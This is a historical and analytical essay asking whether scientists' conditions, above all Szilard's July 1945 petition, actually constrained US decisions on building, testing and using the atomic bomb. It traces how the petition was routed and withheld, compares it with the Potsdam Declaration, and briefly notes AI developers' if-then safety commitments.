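# Can scientists' conditions bind a government's decisions on new weapons?

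## Who decides on a new weapon and what its makers can demand

Governments decide whether to build, test and use weapons, but they depend on scientists and engineers to make new ones. Some of those scientists have tried to set conditions, such as asking a government to use a weapon only after a warning, or to hold off testing for as long as a rival does. Physicists on the American atomic bomb project did this in 1945, and others did so later over the hydrogen bomb, nuclear testing and missile defense. Since 2023, artificial intelligence companies have published limits on what they will build and on how their customers, including armed forces, may use it. The companies control their own products, but hardly any of the others could order or forbid what worried them. The fate of their conditions depended on officials, and different officials have authority over different decisions.

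### The stages of a weapons decision

A new weapon passes through research, building, testing, deployment (giving the armed forces weapons that are ready for use) and use. The state makes a decision at each stage, often through a different person. Arrangements vary by country, and the American rules for nuclear weapons are a well-documented case.

Research on a new weapon needs less permission than building one. A section of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* lets the Atomic Energy Commission, whose weapons work the Department of Energy has since taken over, carry out military research on its own authority. But the agency may produce weapons only with the "express consent and direction" of the President, who must renew that consent at least once a year. Congress supplies the money for the agency's work.

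Officials below the President make many smaller decisions. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear weapons life cycle* (2021) sets out the steps from concept and feasibility studies through engineering and first production to retirement and dismantlement. Under a statute reproduced by OpenJurist, the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Defense and Energy departments, coordinates and approves this work. The Council must give written authorization before full-scale production of a refurbished weapon can begin. Laboratory scientists do much of the work in the early stages, so their refusal to cooperate would probably hinder a government most at that point.

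The President again has the main say at the testing stage. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992, and successive presidents have maintained a voluntary moratorium. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the President can still authorize a test under certain conditions, and preparations would take 24 to 36 months. Congress can legislate on testing and controls the program's budget. But according to the Energy Department's planning document, a President who declared a national emergency could waive the statutes and regulations that impede a test.

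Deployment also requires a presidential order. The President directs the handover of weapons to the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since a September 2025 executive order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes. The statute allows the handover "for such use as he deems necessary in the interest of national defense", so the President decides the purpose.

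The President alone can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him, according to the Congressional Research Service. Senior officers advise him, but the weapons' designers have no part in the discussion. General Mark Milley, then the country's highest-ranking officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch but not in the "chain of command". Officers are required to follow only legal orders, but doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. If missiles were already on their way, the President might have less than ten minutes to decide.

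Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) points out that this power rests on statutes, including the one on handing over weapons, as well as on the President's constitutional role as commander in chief. Some people derive it wholly from that role. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to put a condition on the power, because Congress can amend a statute but cannot remove a constitutional power by passing a law.

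The stages also depend on one another. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War who oversaw the atomic bomb project, defended the bombing of Japan in a magazine article, *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947). He wrote that the project's "entire purpose" was to produce a military weapon, and that nothing else could have justified spending so much time and money on it in wartime. He was answering critics and had good reason to present the bomb's use as the natural result of the work. Even so, he describes a real difficulty for scientists who wait until a weapon exists before objecting to its use, because by then officials have years of spending to justify.

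### The parts and kinds of a conditional demand

A conditional demand takes the form "do not do X unless C" or "if C happens, do Y", and its author addresses it to someone with power over X or Y. It has five parts:

- the trigger, meaning the event or finding that brings the demand into force or, where the demand contains an "unless", releases the addressee from it;
- the required act or restraint;
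- the addressee, who is supposed to act or hold back;
- the judge of the trigger, the person or body whose finding settles whether it has occurred;
- the consequence if the addressee ignores the demand.

One sentence in a 1992 American law restricts nuclear testing by the executive branch and states what would end the restriction. It bars the United States from testing nuclear weapons underground from October 1996 onward, "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test" after the ban begins. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since then, so the ban has lapsed by the law's own terms, and the American moratorium on testing now rests on presidential policy.

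The sentence does not specify who decides whether something counts as a nuclear test. This didn't matter for explosions that the testing governments announced themselves, but smaller experiments are harder to classify. The Congressional Research Service notes that State Department reports since 2019 have stated that Russia carried out experiments with a yield above zero. Had the ban still been in force, someone would have had to rule on these experiments. The sentence also sets no penalty. A President who tested in defiance of the ban would have broken a statute and come into conflict with Congress, which funds the test site. When a demand leaves out the judge or the consequence, the party it addresses usually decides those things itself.

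Experts have put conditions to governments in four main ways.

- Advice comes from someone the government has chosen to listen to. On March 15, 1945, Stimson told President Franklin Roosevelt that the question of how to control atomic energy after the war had to be settled "before the first projectile is used".
- A petition comes from people who ask without an invitation. The Truman Library's *The Decision to Drop the Atomic Bomb* lists one of July 17, 1945, in which the physicist Leo Szilard and other project scientists asked the President not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused surrender terms made public in detail.
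- A participation condition concerns the expert's own work. A chemist might agree to develop a nerve-gas detector and tell the ministry that she will leave if the program turns to making the gas.
- Certification is a formal expert finding that a law or policy requires before a decision, or as a ground for one. The directors of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories must assess the safety and reliability of the stockpile every year for the President and Congress.

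The four ways scientists can press a condition differ in practice mostly in what happens when the official refuses. An adviser can argue again or resign. Petitioners can go to the public, unless secrecy rules stop them. A chemist can refuse to work, which hurts the ministry only if she is hard to replace. Certification looks the strongest of the four because it has legal force, but it can hold up only those decisions that the law makes conditional on it. The yearly stockpile assessments, for instance, inform the President but don't give the laboratory directors a veto over testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* proposes that Congress require a finding of technical need before any test.

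Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have set conditions for themselves in the form of if-then commitments. An if-then commitment is a published promise, by a developer or a government, that if a model shows a stated capability, stated safeguards or a halt will follow. Holden Karnofsky, who helped work out the idea in 2023, gave an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model can talk a beginner through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that ordinary users can't easily get that help from it. If the safeguard isn't ready, release or further development has to wait. Unless a regulator steps in, the developer writes the commitment, has to follow it, and judges whether it has been met.

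### Who was who in 1945

The Manhattan Project was the secret American program, run by the Army with British and Canadian help, that built the first atomic bombs. *Statement on the Atomic Bomb by Secretary of War Stimson* (Stimson, 1945), issued on the day of the Hiroshima attack, describes the project's chain of authority. Roosevelt made the major decisions on the advice of a small policy group. From 1942 Major General Leslie Groves had complete executive charge and answered to Stimson and to the Army's chief of staff, General George Marshall. Congress had provided $1.95 billion by the end of June 1945, largely on trust, since its members accepted that they could not know what the money was for. Security rules limited each worker's knowledge to what the job required, and only a few people in government and science knew the whole project.

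One of the project's research centers was at the University of Chicago, under the cover name Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab. Its physicists built the first nuclear reactor in 1942, and much of the organized dissent of 1945 came from its staff.

Roosevelt died on April 12, 1945. His successor, Harry Truman, had known of the project only as a senator, when he agreed to Stimson's request not to ask about it. On April 25 Stimson and Groves gave him his first full briefing. They brought a three-page memorandum on the political stakes and a 23-page report on the project, and the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much new material in that time. Planning was well advanced by then. In late February the military had picked the Pacific island of Tinian as the base for the atomic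 bombers, and Groves wrote in his report that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

Two committees took up the details. The Target Committee, a group of officers and scientists under Groves, was discussing cities by the start of May. Stimson's Interim Committee, which first met on May 9, had a wider task: to advise on the bomb's use in the war and on atomic policy afterward. The Nuclear Museum counts eight meetings and notes that almost all the members were civilians. Besides Stimson and his deputy George Harrison, they were:

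- James Byrnes, Truman's personal representative and soon to be Secretary of State;
- Ralph Bard of the Navy Department and William Clayton of the State Department;
- Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton, who ran the government's wartime science.

Four physicists with leading roles in the project formed the committee's Scientific Panel: Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, Karl's brother. The panel was also the official link between the project's other scientists and the policymakers, according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. Met Lab physicists were supposed to send any objections through the panel.

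The panel met with the committee on May 31. The next day the committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, against a war plant surrounded by workers' houses. Bard later dissented from the recommendation to give no warning. Stimson described the committee's function as "entirely advisory" and wrote that he had reached similar conclusions independently. He took the recommendation to Truman on June 6.

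Arthur Compton briefed the Met Lab on June 2. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, the staff felt that having built the bomb gave them a right to help decide its use. A group under the physicist James Franck wrote a dissenting report. The Scientific Panel disagreed with it, and on June 21 the Interim Committee stood by its own earlier recommendation.

The project tested a bomb in the New Mexico desert on July 16, while Truman was in Potsdam, Germany, to meet Churchill and Stalin. On July 25 the acting chief of staff, General Thomas Handy, sent the strike order to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the bomber forces. Malloy (2009) writes in *Four Days in May* that this order is the closest thing there is to a presidential directive on using the bomb. Bombers struck Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki on August 9.

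Historians disagree about how much Truman decided, and *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), an annotated collection of declassified documents, sets out their positions. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin hold that he made a real choice between forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption that the bomb would and should be used, and Robert Norris calls it a decision "not to override previous plans". The surviving paperwork fits Bernstein and Norris better, since people below the President chose the base and the targets and drew up the strike order. Groves said much the same in an interview around 1963, though Wellerstein warns that his late recollections are self-serving. If this reading is right, a scientist who wanted to stop the bomb in July had to persuade Truman to interrupt a plan already under way.

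Truman interrupted the atomic bombing once. The July order had left the air forces free to drop further bombs as soon as the project could supply them. On August 10 Groves reported to Marshall that the next bomb would be ready ahead of schedule. Marshall wrote at the bottom of the memorandum that the bomb was not to be released over Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon, according to a cabinet member's diary, Truman said he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing.

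## What it means for a condition to bind a government

A government can act as a condition requires for reasons unrelated to the people who set it. Truman halted the atomic bombing on August 10, 1945, which many of the project's scientists would have welcomed, but nothing suggests that he did it because they had asked. Judging what a condition achieved therefore means asking whether it reached the decision-maker, whether he understood it as its author did, whether he complied with it, and whether it constrained him.

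A minister may read a condition and misunderstand it, or understand it and ignore it. He may also accept its wording but interpret it as requiring very little. The Scientific Panel's advice to inform other powers before using the bomb, for example, could mean a full briefing or a single remark. Compliance only requires that a minister's conduct match the condition, so he can comply with one that nobody has shown him. It is harder for a condition to constrain him, and much harder to prove that it did.

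### A test for binding

Take a condition of the form "do not do X unless C". It binds a decision-maker if both of these statements are true:

- with the condition in place and C unmet, he would not have done X;
- without the condition, and with C still unmet, he would have done X.

Suppose scientists tell a defense ministry not to test a missile until it has evacuated the islands under the flight path. This condition binds the ministry only if the ministry was willing to launch over people and held back because of the condition. The condition has no force if the ministry would launch over inhabited islands anyway, and it changes nothing if the ministry would never do so, whatever the scientists said.

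Once the islanders have left and the missile has flown, both statements concern events that never happened, so historians have to judge them from plans, orders and what officials said at the time. They can be most confident when the person who was held back admits it, as Groves did over the choice of targets. Stimson insisted on removing Kyoto from the list, and Truman backed him. In his interview of around 1963, Groves said that Kyoto "would have been the first city bombed", and Wellerstein notes that he still regarded Stimson's efforts as "interference". Groves had resented the limit, which makes his admission more credible than usual, and Kyoto does not appear in the strike order.

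Often several causes favor the same decision. On August 10 Truman was considering Japan's first offer of surrender. According to the diary of his commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, he also told the cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible". Either the offer or his horror might have been enough to stop the bombing. If so, removing one would have changed nothing, and the test would count neither as a cause. A condition can go uncounted in the same way when an official had another sufficient reason to hold back. It is then more useful to ask whether the condition would have been enough by itself.

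Records can be missing or misleading. When Truman met his military advisers on June 18, the meeting's secretary wrote only that they had discussed "certain other matters", which probably included the bomb. According to Burr, John McCloy, Stimson's assistant secretary, later recalled proposing that the United States tell Japan about the weapon if an offer to let Japan keep its emperor failed. In another account, McCloy asked, "Why not use the bomb?"

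Surviving documents can also be misread. At Potsdam Truman wrote "Release when ready but not sooner than August 2" on the back of a telegram. Prologue Magazine explains that he was approving a press statement, but some people have taken the note for his written approval of the bombing, which would suggest he had held the air force back until that date. Even Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee secretary who carried the statement to Potsdam, at first found the note ambiguous when Johnson (1989) showed it to him in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview*.

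The most important difficulty for the scientists' petition is that a state may already intend to do what the condition requires. Its conduct then matches the condition, and the condition's author may take the credit. If officials adopted a plan before the condition reached them, the condition cannot have caused the plan. It could still matter later if the officials were tempted to drop the plan and the condition stopped them.

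### The petition and its first draft

Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked Truman for two things on behalf of 70 signers at the Met Lab. First, he should rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs in the war unless it had "made public in detail" the terms it would impose on Japan and Japan, "knowing these terms", had refused to surrender. Second, if both conditions were met, he should decide himself whether to use the bombs, in light of the petition's arguments and "all the other moral responsibilities which are involved".

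A Japanese refusal alone would therefore not have permitted an attack. The President would still have had to decide, taking into account the signers' reasons for restraint. They warned that a nation that set the precedent of using atomic bombs might have to bear responsibility for "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale", and that rival powers with such bombs would put American cities in constant danger.

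Two weeks earlier, Szilard (1945) had made a stricter request in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*. In the draft of July 3, he asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". He included an exception only in his reasoning, where he wrote that the United States should not use the bomb, "at least not unless" it announced its terms and gave Japan an opportunity to surrender. Even if Japan refused, the result would only have been a possible "re-examination" of the American position. Szilard also wrote more angrily in this draft, comparing the American raids on Japanese cities to the German raids on England, which the American public had condemned a few years before.

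The draft drew 59 signatures, but Szilard never submitted it and rewrote it to gain more support. His revision made the condition more exact by adding the words "in detail" to the draft's request for a public announcement. But it also made the main request much easier to satisfy. To grant the draft's request, Truman would have had to refrain from using the bomb for the time being. Under the final version, he could publish a list of terms, wait for Japan to reject them, and then consider an attack.

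In the final version, Szilard also didn't define how much detail was enough or how long Japan should have to reply. He didn't say who would decide these questions, so in practice Truman would have decided them.

### Whether the government complied

Within three weeks of the petition, the United States had published terms, Japan had dismissed them, and an American crew had dropped the bomb.

| Date in 1945 | Event |
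|---|---|
| July 2 | Stimson gives Truman a draft warning to Japan |
| July 3 | Szilard drafts his first version of the petition |
| July 17 | Szilard and 69 others sign the final version |
| July 24 | Stimson shows Truman the expected dates of the atomic attacks |
| July 25 | Handy signs the strike order |
| July 26 | The United States, Britain and China issue the Potsdam Declaration |
| July 28 | Japan's prime minister dismisses the declaration |
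| August 6 | The United States bombs Hiroshima |

The Potsdam Declaration was a public demand for the surrender of Japan's armed forces. Most of the thirteen numbered paragraphs in the State Department's text, *Proclamation by the Heads of Governments* (1945), set out terms. The Allies would occupy parts of Japan, disarm its forces, try war criminals and take reparations. Japan would keep its four main islands and some minor ones, along with enough industry to sustain its economy. The occupiers would leave once the Japanese people had freely established a "peacefully inclined and responsible government".

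The declaration arguably met the petition's standard. Szilard had wanted the terms to assure the Japanese that they could expect "a life devoted to peaceful pursuits in their homeland". The declaration promised that Japanese soldiers could go home "with the opportunity to lead peaceful and productive lives".

But the declaration did not mention the emperor, as the Nuclear Museum's *Proclamation Defining Terms for Japanese Surrender* (1945) points out. The petition didn't mention him either, but it is hard to call surrender terms detailed when they leave out what will happen to the head of state. American officials knew how much his fate mattered. On July 2, in *The Secretary of War (Stimson) to the President*, Stimson advised that an offer to allow a constitutional monarchy under the existing dynasty would "substantially add to the chances of acceptance", and he enclosed a draft declaration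 that contained such an offer.

Several people then objected to the sentence, for different reasons. Leahy (1945), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff to the President*, passed on the military chiefs' worry that the emperor's devotees might read it as a plan to depose or execute him and enthrone a relative. The chiefs also worried that Japanese radicals might read it as a promise to preserve emperor worship. They preferred to say that the Japanese could choose their own form of government, and they wanted no statement that would stop the Allies from using the emperor's authority to order his troops to surrender.

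Archibald MacLeish, an assistant secretary of state, opposed the concession itself. In a paper of July 6, published by the State Department (1945), he argued that if the government was going to change its policy of unconditional surrender, it should "state explicitly what it is we are doing", because the American public had a right to know. But his argument also supports the view that the published terms fell short, because the final text neither promised to keep the throne nor threatened to abolish it.

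Stimson tried again on July 24. In a diary entry printed with *The Secretary of War (Stimson) to the President* (1945), he wrote that reassurance about the dynasty might "make or mar" Japan's acceptance. By then Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had told him "they preferred not to put it in", and the text had gone to China's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, for approval. Stimson asked Truman to consider reassuring Japan privately if this one point held up a surrender. Truman said he had that in mind.

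Historians disagree about whether the missing sentence would have changed Japan's answer. Burr quotes Herbert Bix's view that Japan's leaders would "probably not" have surrendered even if Truman had clarified the emperor's status. An intercepted exchange from July supports Bix. Japan's ambassador in Moscow advised his foreign minister to accept unconditional surrender provided only that the imperial house survive, and the minister refused. Yet on August 10, after both bombs and the Soviet declaration of war, Japan offered to accept the declaration if it left the emperor's prerogatives intact. The petition's condition does not depend on who is right, because Szilard asked that Japan know the terms before refusing them, and Japan's government did not know the one about the emperor.

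The refusal is also open to argument, though the American government had good reason to treat Japan's response as one. In *Press Conference Statement by Prime Minister Suzuki* (1945), Japan's prime minister called the declaration a "rehash" of an earlier Allied statement and said that his government could only "ignore it entirely". The Japanese word he used, *mokusatsu*, has led to a long debate about whether he meant to reject the terms or to withhold comment. His foreign minister was telling the ambassador in Moscow that the government had adopted "a policy of careful study". But Suzuki also promised to "resolutely fight" on, and his government sent no acceptance in the nine days before the bombing of Hiroshima.

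So the United States arguably complied with the petition's first request. The doubt about the emperor seems the more serious one, because officials left out a term they had themselves identified as important. Truman could not meet the second request, to weigh the petition's moral arguments, because he was abroad when Szilard finished the petition and, as Burr notes, never saw it.

### Why compliance was not binding

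A petition that never reached Truman could have constrained him only if someone else had read it and pressed its condition on him. The documents suggest that the warning had other origins. Stimson's draft of July 2 came a day before Szilard's first draft and 15 days before the final petition. It already promised Japanese soldiers a return to "peaceful and productive lives", so the similarity between the petition and the declaration on this point did not come from Szilard. Truman would almost certainly have issued the same declaration if Szilard had written nothing.

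Truman also timed the warning to Japan around the bomb. On July 16, Stimson (1945), in *The Secretary of War (Stimson) to the Secretary of State*, urged the Allies to warn Japan "rather earlier than later" and to follow up with a heavier warning if it fought on. The next day, Byrnes opposed an early warning and outlined a timetable that Truman had apparently approved, so Stimson "pressed it no further". On July 23, Truman said he would send the warning as soon as he heard the definite day of the operation. When Stimson brought him the dates the next morning, Truman was "highly delighted" and said they gave him "his cue for his warning".

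The strike order made the attack depend on the weather and the supply of bombs, and shows no sign of a condition about surrender terms. Handy (1945), in *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945*, instructed Spaatz to deliver the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki "as soon as weather will permit visual bombing after about 3 August", and further bombs "as soon as made ready by the project staff". A draft of July 24, held by the National Security Archive (1945), already contained the instruction about the weather and the date. Nobody told Spaatz to wait for the Potsdam Declaration or to check how Japan had answered it.

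Japan's answer still mattered. Had Japan surrendered on July 28, Truman would surely have called off the attack, with or without a petition, since there would have been no war left to end. Nobody can establish whether he would have postponed the bombing if Chiang had been slow to approve the declaration. He may have cared enough about giving a warning first to wait a few days. Waiting would show some attachment to his own plan, but it wouldn't show that the scientists had constrained him.

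Truman's account supports this reading. In an undated note that the Truman Library files under June 18, 1945, Truman recalled suggesting that, once the test had taken place, "we give Japan a chance to stop the war by a surrender". He added that "Japan refused to surrender" and that the bombings followed. This is close to the sequence Szilard asked for, so the note is some evidence of compliance, though Truman wrote it afterward and had an interest in the outcome. The note is also evidence that the petition did not bind him, because he presents the chance to surrender as his own idea, from a month before the petition.

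Truman's diary for July 25 is better evidence, since he wrote it before the Potsdam Declaration went out. He expected Japan to reject the warning, "but we will have given them the chance". The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues that Truman needed Japan's refusal to justify using the bomb. If Hasegawa is right, publishing the terms helped to justify an attack, which is the opposite of what the petition's signers wanted. The diary is consistent with his argument but doesn't prove it, because Truman could have expected a refusal without wanting one.

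### Conditions with formal standing

The petition had no legal force, and its signers had no say over the bomb's use. Britain was in a stronger position because Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed at Quebec on August 19, 1943 that neither country would use an atomic weapon against third parties "without each other's consent". Each government could say whether it had consented, so there could be little argument about whether the condition had been met.

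American officials understood this condition and complied with it. On July 4, Stimson chaired a meeting at the Pentagon of the committee that the Quebec Agreement had set up. Bundy and Makins (1945), in *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, recorded that Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson announced the British government's agreement to the use of the bomb against Japan, and that the committee took note. Wilson added that Churchill might want to discuss the matter with Truman at their coming conference. The minutes mention no British demand for a warning or for particular surrender terms.

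It is less certain whether the clause constrained the Americans. It did give them a formal step to complete before they used the bomb. On June 21, however, the Interim Committee had recommended revoking it, which Burr reads as an early impulse toward sole American control. The committee's members evidently thought the clause had some force, or they would have had no reason to revoke it. But they also didn't want Britain to have a veto, and might well have advised Truman to override one.

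Britain agreed 13 days later, so we don't know what he would have done if it had refused. Ignoring a refusal would at least have meant breaking a written agreement with his closest ally, a consequence that the petition's signers could not impose. The clause therefore bound the Americans to ask, but there is no good evidence that it would have stopped the bombing. The clause also didn't last long. Later minutes published by the State Department show the two governments working on a document to replace the Quebec Agreement.

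Marshall's note of August 10 barred the commanders below him from releasing another atomic bomb over Japan without Truman's express authority. Until then, the atomic bombing would have continued unless Truman stopped it, but afterward the air forces had to wait for his order.

Military planning continued in the meantime. According to Wellerstein, Groves was doing everything he could to have the next bomb ready soon. On August 13 a senior Army planner, General John Hull, discussed with one of Groves's colonels whether to save further bombs to support an invasion.

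The note probably did bind the commanders. Burr reports that senior air officers had apparently been unwilling to take responsibility for the first atomic attack and had sought formal authorization from Marshall. Officers that cautious were unlikely to drop a third bomb against his written instruction, whereas the July order would have had them use it. But the note was never tested, because Groves was planning for an attack sometime after August 17 and Japan surrendered on August 14.

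Marshall's note required only Truman's own order, so Truman was free to lift the restriction whenever he chose, and he came close to doing so. Around midday on August 14, with no word yet from Japan, he told the British diplomat John Balfour "sadly" that he now had "no alternative" but to order an atomic attack on Tokyo. The surrender arrived a few hours later. Unredacted's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017) notes that no bomb would have been available for another week, and that Truman may not have known this.

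## Conditions that never reached the President in 1945

Truman never saw Szilard's petition. Even if he had read its plea about bombing cities, he might not have realized that his own target was a city. He could also have learned of the scientists' worries from an adviser without seeing the petition.

### Two earlier approaches to leaders

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who had escaped from occupied Denmark and was advising the bomb project, met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August. He wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the project before the bomb was finished and to propose international control, because he expected an arms race otherwise. The meeting with Churchill went badly. Roosevelt was friendly, and Bohr left thinking that the President agreed with him.

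But in September the two leaders signed a memorandum at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York, rejecting the proposal to tell the world about the project. They also called for inquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure that he leaked nothing to the Russians. Bohr had delivered his request in person, and both men probably understood what they were rejecting. It is hard to tell what Roosevelt was thinking when he seemed to agree with Bohr. *FDR and the bomb* (Wellerstein, 2016) calls him one of the most enigmatic figures of the early program.

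Szilard had hoped to see Roosevelt in the spring of 1945, but Roosevelt died first. Truman's staff sent him to James Byrnes, who was not yet Secretary of State. On May 28 Szilard visited Byrnes in Spartanburg, South Carolina, with his colleagues Harold Urey and Walter Bartky. He argued that the United States should not reveal the bomb by testing or using it until the government knew how it would avoid an arms race with the Soviet Union.

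According to Szilard's later account, Byrnes answered that Congress would want to know what it had got for its money, and that a show of the bomb might make the Soviets more manageable in Eastern Europe. Byrnes wrote in his memoirs that Szilard's manner and his wish to take part in policymaking had made a poor impression on him. Both men thought the bomb would impress Moscow, which Szilard saw as a danger and Byrnes as an advantage. Three days after the meeting, Byrnes helped decide what the Interim Committee would recommend.

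### How the petition traveled

In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* (Szilard, 1945), Szilard told colleagues at other project sites that his petition might have only a small chance of influencing events. He still thought it important for many scientists to go "clearly and unmistakably on record" as morally opposed to using the bomb.

Szilard hoped that the physicist Edward Teller would circulate the petition at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. According to some accounts, Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, forbade this. Howard Gest concludes in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that Oppenheimer only talked Teller out of it. Gest had signed a petition himself as a young chemist at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, and later searched the archives to find out what had happened to it.

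Teller said afterward that he regretted taking Oppenheimer's advice. But in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (Teller, 1945), he wrote "I decided to do nothing" and told Szilard that no amount of protesting would "save our souls". The historian Martin Sherwin doubts that Teller and Oppenheimer ever disagreed on the matter. The letter fits Sherwin's view, although Oppenheimer may already have persuaded Teller by then. Word of the petition got around Los Alamos anyway, and the Nuclear Museum mentions that Lilli Hornig, a chemist there, heard about it.

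The physicist Eugene Wigner carried a copy of the petition to Oak Ridge. By one account, the Army stopped its circulation there and a colonel "bawled out" Wigner, because the text hinted that the bomb was nearly ready. Gest found 67 signatures on a separate Oak Ridge petition. Its signers wanted the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon before using it "without restriction", and to give Japan time to consider the consequences of refusing to surrender.

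Another 18 people signed a version dated July 13, which replaced Szilard's request with three conditions. It required that Japan first be given a chance to surrender on terms that allowed it to develop peacefully. It also required convincing warnings to Japan that a new weapon would be used if it refused, and that America's allies share responsibility for the decision.

The government complied with neither of these petitions. It held no demonstration, and the Potsdam Declaration threatened Japan with "prompt and utter destruction" but did not mention a new weapon. Britain's consent on July 4 partly met the condition about allies. So the claim that the United States did what its scientists asked could be true only of Szilard's own final text.

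Other scientists signed counter-petitions in favor of using the bomb. Arthur Compton quoted one in his memoirs. Its signers asked whether the men risking their lives in the war were not entitled to the weapons designed for them, and wanted the bomb used at once if it would save even a handful of Americans.

Groves was looking for grounds to act against Szilard, whom he already had under surveillance. On July 4, a day after Szilard drafted the first version of his petition, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, who had once employed Szilard at Oxford. Groves asked what Cherwell and Szilard had discussed in Washington in 1943. If Szilard had given away secrets, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act, according to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Dannen, 1995).

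Cherwell's reply did not help Groves. Cherwell recalled that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness", and that Szilard had refused to discuss a point from their own work at Oxford because he now worked for the Americans. Szilard had mostly talked about how to prevent an arms race, and Cherwell had not taken him very seriously.

Szilard's colleagues pressed him to send the petition through official channels, and he reluctantly agreed. He put it in an envelope addressed by hand to the President and asked that no one open it except the person authorized to open the President's mail. Gest traced the petition's route.

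| Holder | Dates in 1945 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur Compton, then Colonel Kenneth Nichols | July 19 to July 25 | Compton passed the petition to Nichols, the Army engineer in charge at Oak Ridge, who sent it to Groves with the other petitions |
| General Groves | July 25 to August 1 | His office kept the papers for a week |
| Stimson's office | From August 1 | George Harrison, Stimson's assistant, put them in a secret file |

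By the time the petition reached Stimson's office, Handy had signed the strike order a week earlier. Hiroshima was five days away.

Nichols had recommended sending the papers on to the President "with the proper comments". He thought this would help control scientists who had political ideas about the weapon and keep them to "proper channels". He also assured Groves that the papers, taken together, "generally support the present plans for use of the weapon", and cited a poll of Chicago scientists whose answers others have interpreted quite differently.

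Groves left no explanation for the week's delay. Gest believes Groves wanted to prevent even a remote chance that the scientists might influence Truman. Routine handling of secret papers could also account for a few days, but the letter to Cherwell makes Gest's explanation more plausible.

The reasons for stopping the petition in Stimson's office come from Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, who wrote a memorandum for the files in May 1946. He gave three:

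- the "proper authorities" had already settled the question of using the bomb;
- the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel;
- the President was out of the country.

Truman's absence is the weakest of these explanations, because Stimson's office could get a document to him quickly when it wanted to. Arneson told Johnson that when he took the press statement to Potsdam at the end of the conference, he was the only passenger, and the ground crew lit drums of oil so that his plane could land at night.

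The argument about the Scientific Panel is better, but the panel's members had already rejected an alternative to military use, so they were poorly placed to speak for people who still wanted one. The first reason probably mattered most, since Stimson's staff regarded the decision as made and saw no point in giving the President an argument against it.

Arneson also wrongly described the petition as "urging that the bomb not be used in the present war". Szilard's final version allowed for its use if Japan refused published terms. Nichols handled the same bundle of papers and took it as support for the existing plans. Neither man passed on the condition, so Truman might not have got an accurate answer from either of them even if he had asked what the scientists wanted.

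After Hiroshima, Szilard tried to publish the petition, but Groves had it classified as secret, and it stayed secret until 1958. An officer who wrote to explain the order guessed that Groves feared readers would conclude there had been dissension in the project. The file also contains two later lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often note when they left their jobs. Gene Dannen, who published details of both lists with the petition, infers that officials used them for retaliation, which is a reasonable suspicion, though the lists alone don't prove it.

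Senior officials could also have trouble reaching Truman. Ralph Bard, the Navy undersecretary who wanted Japan warned, put his dissent in a memorandum that Harrison sent to Stimson on June 28. Burr reports that Bard later denied some writers' claim that he then argued his case to Truman at the White House. The White House appointment logs support his denial. The historian Peter Kuznick concludes that the warnings reached Truman's closest advisers, if not Truman himself.

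### What Truman understood about the target

On July 25, Truman wrote in his diary that he had told Stimson to use the bomb so that "soldiers and sailors are the target and not women and children". He added that the target would be "a purely military one". This was untrue of Hiroshima, a large city with a military base, where fewer than a tenth of the casualties were military. The Target Committee had deliberately looked for a city. In May it had agreed that any strictly military objective should lie within a much larger area exposed to the blast, so that an inaccurate drop would not waste the bomb.

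Most historians have assumed Truman knew that Hiroshima was not a purely military target. Wellerstein argues in *A "purely military" target?* (2018) that Truman sincerely misunderstood, and develops the argument in his recent book, *The Most Awful Responsibility*. He traces the mistake to Truman's conversations with Stimson about Kyoto. Stimson wanted to spare Kyoto, so he emphasized how civilian it was and how military Hiroshima was by comparison. Truman took the difference to be much greater than it was.

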